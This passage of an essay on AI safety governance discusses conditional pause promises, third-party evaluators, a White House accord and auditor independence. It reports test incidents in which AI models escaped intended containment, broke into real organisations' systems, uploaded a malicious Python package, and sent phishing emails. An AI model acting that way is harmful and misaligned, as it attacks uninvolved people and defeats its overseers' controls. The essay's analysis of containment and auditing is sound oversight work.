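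That defence is reasonable, but it supports the critics' main point about evidence. If well-informed observers doubted the pledge while it was in force, anyone who cited it as a safeguard was relying on very weak evidence. The new promises can change quickly too. Anthropic revised the policy again in April and May, brought version 3.4 into effect on 8 July, and still lists an appendix on competitors. Anyone who relies on such a promise needs to know which version will be in force when the safeguard is needed.

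### Promises that depend on rivals

An emergency is a bad time to find out whether a rival has met a condition. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgement. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models with excellent safeguards. If Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the promise to match them would not clearly apply, even though all four had excellent safeguards.

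The condition is also most likely to fail when a pause would be most useful. In a close race, companies have strong reasons to cut corners and to hide how much progress they have made. And if every company promises only to match the others, they can all keep their promises with weak safeguards.

But an unconditional promise may be worth even less. A company that expects a long pause to ruin it will probably find a reason not to pause, and its investors know this. The company might actually keep a conditional promise, and regulators can see from the condition which obstacle to remove. If a law required every developer to pause under the same circumstances, a company that had sincerely promised to pause alongside its rivals would have no reason to object. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for stronger regulation.

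A developer can promise a short emergency shutdown regardless of what its rivals do. Stopping a model for an hour, or for a few days while engineers repair a fault, does little harm to a company's competitive position. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories would do the same. A regulator should be suspicious if a developer tries to make a short shutdown depend on its competitors. Competition is a much stronger reason for attaching that condition to a pause that could last a year.

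### Tests that reached real companies

A test contractor that promises to keep a model off the internet can do so without cooperation from its client's rivals. Even so, promises of this kind failed repeatedly in 2026.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model got onto the internet and then into a real organisation's systems, with a different organisation affected each time. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees that tests models for several leading developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

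The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. They were told they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, the models got into the real systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. One model also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

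OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target.

The companies give different accounts of who was responsible for containment. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which implies that both had a part in it. OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes internet access as "unintentionally made available", which doesn't assign the mistake to anyone. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports his view that Irregular made an error and the models then made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

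These accounts agree that the technical fault was in Irregular's test environment. They leave open who should have checked the connection before the tests began. If each side thought the other had done so, the contract or the working instructions were too vague. A developer could avoid this by having a short program try to reach an outside website from inside the environment before every test, and cancelling the test if the program succeeds.

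Irregular's spokesperson said the incidents at the three developers had the same cause, and declined to say whether other clients were affected. This is a common-cause failure, in which one contractor's mistake caused containment to fail at three competing companies. Each company may have thought a specialist was safer than its own staff, and could have been right on average, but using the same specialist exposed all three to the same mistakes.

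The problems went beyond the use of a contractor. OpenAI itself was responsible for containing the models that attacked Hugging Face. Martin reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers. The institute had allowed internet access for the test, so the model did not have to get past a barrier.

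There were three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. This low rate isn't enough to show that containment was excellent. To judge that, one would need to know how many runs had an open connection, whether or not the model used it.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported later. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had relied on AI agents and overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. An outside checker can therefore improve a company's own search by asking to see the records, even before the checker reaches any conclusions.

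### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

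According to the National Law Review, the accord does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what counts as independence, how they should test, what they must report, or whether anyone outside the company may read the results. It also does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report private and claim to have honoured the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may settle some of these questions.

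The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It argues that auditors can find faults in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed, and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. It also repeats a suggestion that because the commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks them. Such enforcement would give the commitments some legal force.

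But the FTC would need to show what the company had failed to do. It could probably do this if a company never hired an auditor, but it would have a much harder case against one with weak controls, because the accord does not define "robust". Cato itself asks who would decide this, what sanctions the government could impose, and what would happen to a new company that never signed. The accord places no duties or limits on the government, so a developer cannot tell whether a good audit would protect it from a sudden order like the one against Fable 5.

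### Who chooses the auditor

California has gone further in defining who may check AI companies. Random Lengths News summarises two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom's November recommendations would make such testing compulsory.

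A registry can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company under review. It is less useful against the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described, because an auditor who depends on a company for access can feel that pressure even if the company pays them nothing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

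Anthropic has set strict independence criteria for the external reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. They and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. A specialist firm whose main clients are AI developers would struggle to meet these criteria. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers itself. It guarantees a review only for reports that cover highly capable models and omit information important for judging the risk, and it decides whether a report meets both conditions.

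Pressure on an auditor can make a pass weaker evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose that before an audit, a shutdown mechanism is equally likely to work or to have a serious flaw. A good auditor passes 95 per cent of working mechanisms and 20 per cent of flawed ones. A pass from this auditor raises the chance that the mechanism works from 50 to 83 per cent. If soft pressure leads the auditor to pass 40 per cent of flawed mechanisms, a pass raises the chance to only 70 per cent.

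Shopping for an auditor does similar damage even when every auditor is honest. If the developer privately hires three good auditors who make independent mistakes and publishes only the best result, a flawed mechanism gets at least one pass 49 per cent of the time. A published pass then means only a 67 per cent chance that the mechanism works, and the reader can't tell from the certificate that the developer shopped for it.

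If state officials assigned the auditors, as California's experts suggested, a developer could no longer choose its own or punish a strict one by replacing it the next year. The companies would apparently still pay, since CalMatters reports that the experts also proposed a surcharge on the fees. However, an official could assign a harsh auditor to a company the government dislikes. Drawing auditors at random from a long enough list of qualified firms would reduce that risk. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. Together, these measures are better than relying on each auditor to resist pressure.

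### What an audit cannot add

An auditor's opinion describes the past, even if the auditor is perfectly independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor who found Irregular's test machines properly isolated on Monday could not have known whether someone would change a setting on Tuesday.

An auditor can't make anyone keep a promise. If a cloud provider has signed a precise agreement but never practised a shutdown, the auditor can confirm that the agreement exists, that the provider has enough staff, and that nobody has rehearsed. This is useful because it rules out some ways the promise could fail. The audit cannot make up for the missing rehearsal, and a regulator should not count the auditor's signature as a second safeguard.

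Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. A clean result would show that Anthropic wrote its reports and submitted them to the right people, but it would show almost nothing about whether the safeguards described in those reports work.

### Two commitments and the nuclear tests

The six tests drawn from nuclear planning help show where an AI promise is weak. The table applies them to two cases. The first is the containment of models in Irregular's tests, assuming Irregular had promised to keep the models off the internet. The second is Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead.

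| Test | Containment by Irregular | Anthropic's promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, over its own test machines | Yes, over its own models |
| Capacity | Yes; closing a connection takes no unusual resources | Yes for stopping work; doubtful for judging how close rivals are |
| Specificity | Apparently poor, since Anthropic described a misunderstanding | Poor; "significant lead" and "strong argument" leave much to judgement |
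| Rehearsal | Possible before every run; either nobody tested the connection or the test failed | The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June tested only an end to customer access |
| Incentive | Strong, because its business depends on trust | Mixed, because a delay costs revenue and uses up the lead |
| Fallback | The developer's own monitoring, which did not prevent the break-ins | A government order, where the law allows one |

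Irregular's problems were vague wording and too little rehearsal. Both are easy to fix, so a contractor that has fixed them could soon provide good evidence. Clearer wording and more practice would also improve Anthropic's promise, but its main weakness would remain, because the company might still want to break it. Removing that weakness would require changing the company's incentives, for example through a penalty or a rule that also binds competitors.

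### Whether an unrehearsed promise counts for anything

A regulator could count every unrehearsed promise as zero. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the chance of success after n trials without a failure, (n + 1)/(n + 2), offers some support for this rule. It gives a promise with no trials a 50 per cent chance of holding, and five such promises only a 3 per cent chance of all holding, so treating that combined chance as zero would lose little accuracy. To justify the 95 per cent in the earlier example on this basis alone, each of the five parties would need 18 successful trials in a row.

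Giving unrehearsed promises no weight in a safety case would stop developers from filling it with letters of support, and would give every partner a reason to practise what it has promised to do.

But complete ignorance is rare. A cloud provider stops customers' programs every day, and a regulator who knows this has good reason to put the chance of success above 50 per cent. The American evacuation studies showed that officials often perform well even without a plan. If one unrehearsed promise counts as zero, so does the whole chain, and a developer with four well-drilled partners and one new one gets the same result as a developer with no partners. A partner that has signed a detailed contract would also count for no more than one that has refused to sign, which would discourage developers from negotiating good contracts.

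A better rule would consider why nobody has rehearsed the promise. If a drill would be cheap, as it would be for a cloud provider or a test contractor, the regulator should give the promise no credit until the drill takes place. Refusing a cheap drill is also some evidence of how a party would behave in an emergency. Where a full rehearsal is impossible, the promise deserves some credit for its terms, the penalties for breaking it and the party's past conduct, but the developer should also have to show what would happen if the party did nothing.

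The leading AI companies could practise parts of a year-long pause, even though no one can rehearse the whole thing. They could each stop one training run for a day, let outside inspectors confirm that the machines were idle, and exchange evidence about their safeguards. This would show whether the companies could verify one another's conduct, though it would not prove that they would pause when billions of dollars were at stake. Anthropic's conditional promise requires such verification, which Anthropic expects to be difficult.
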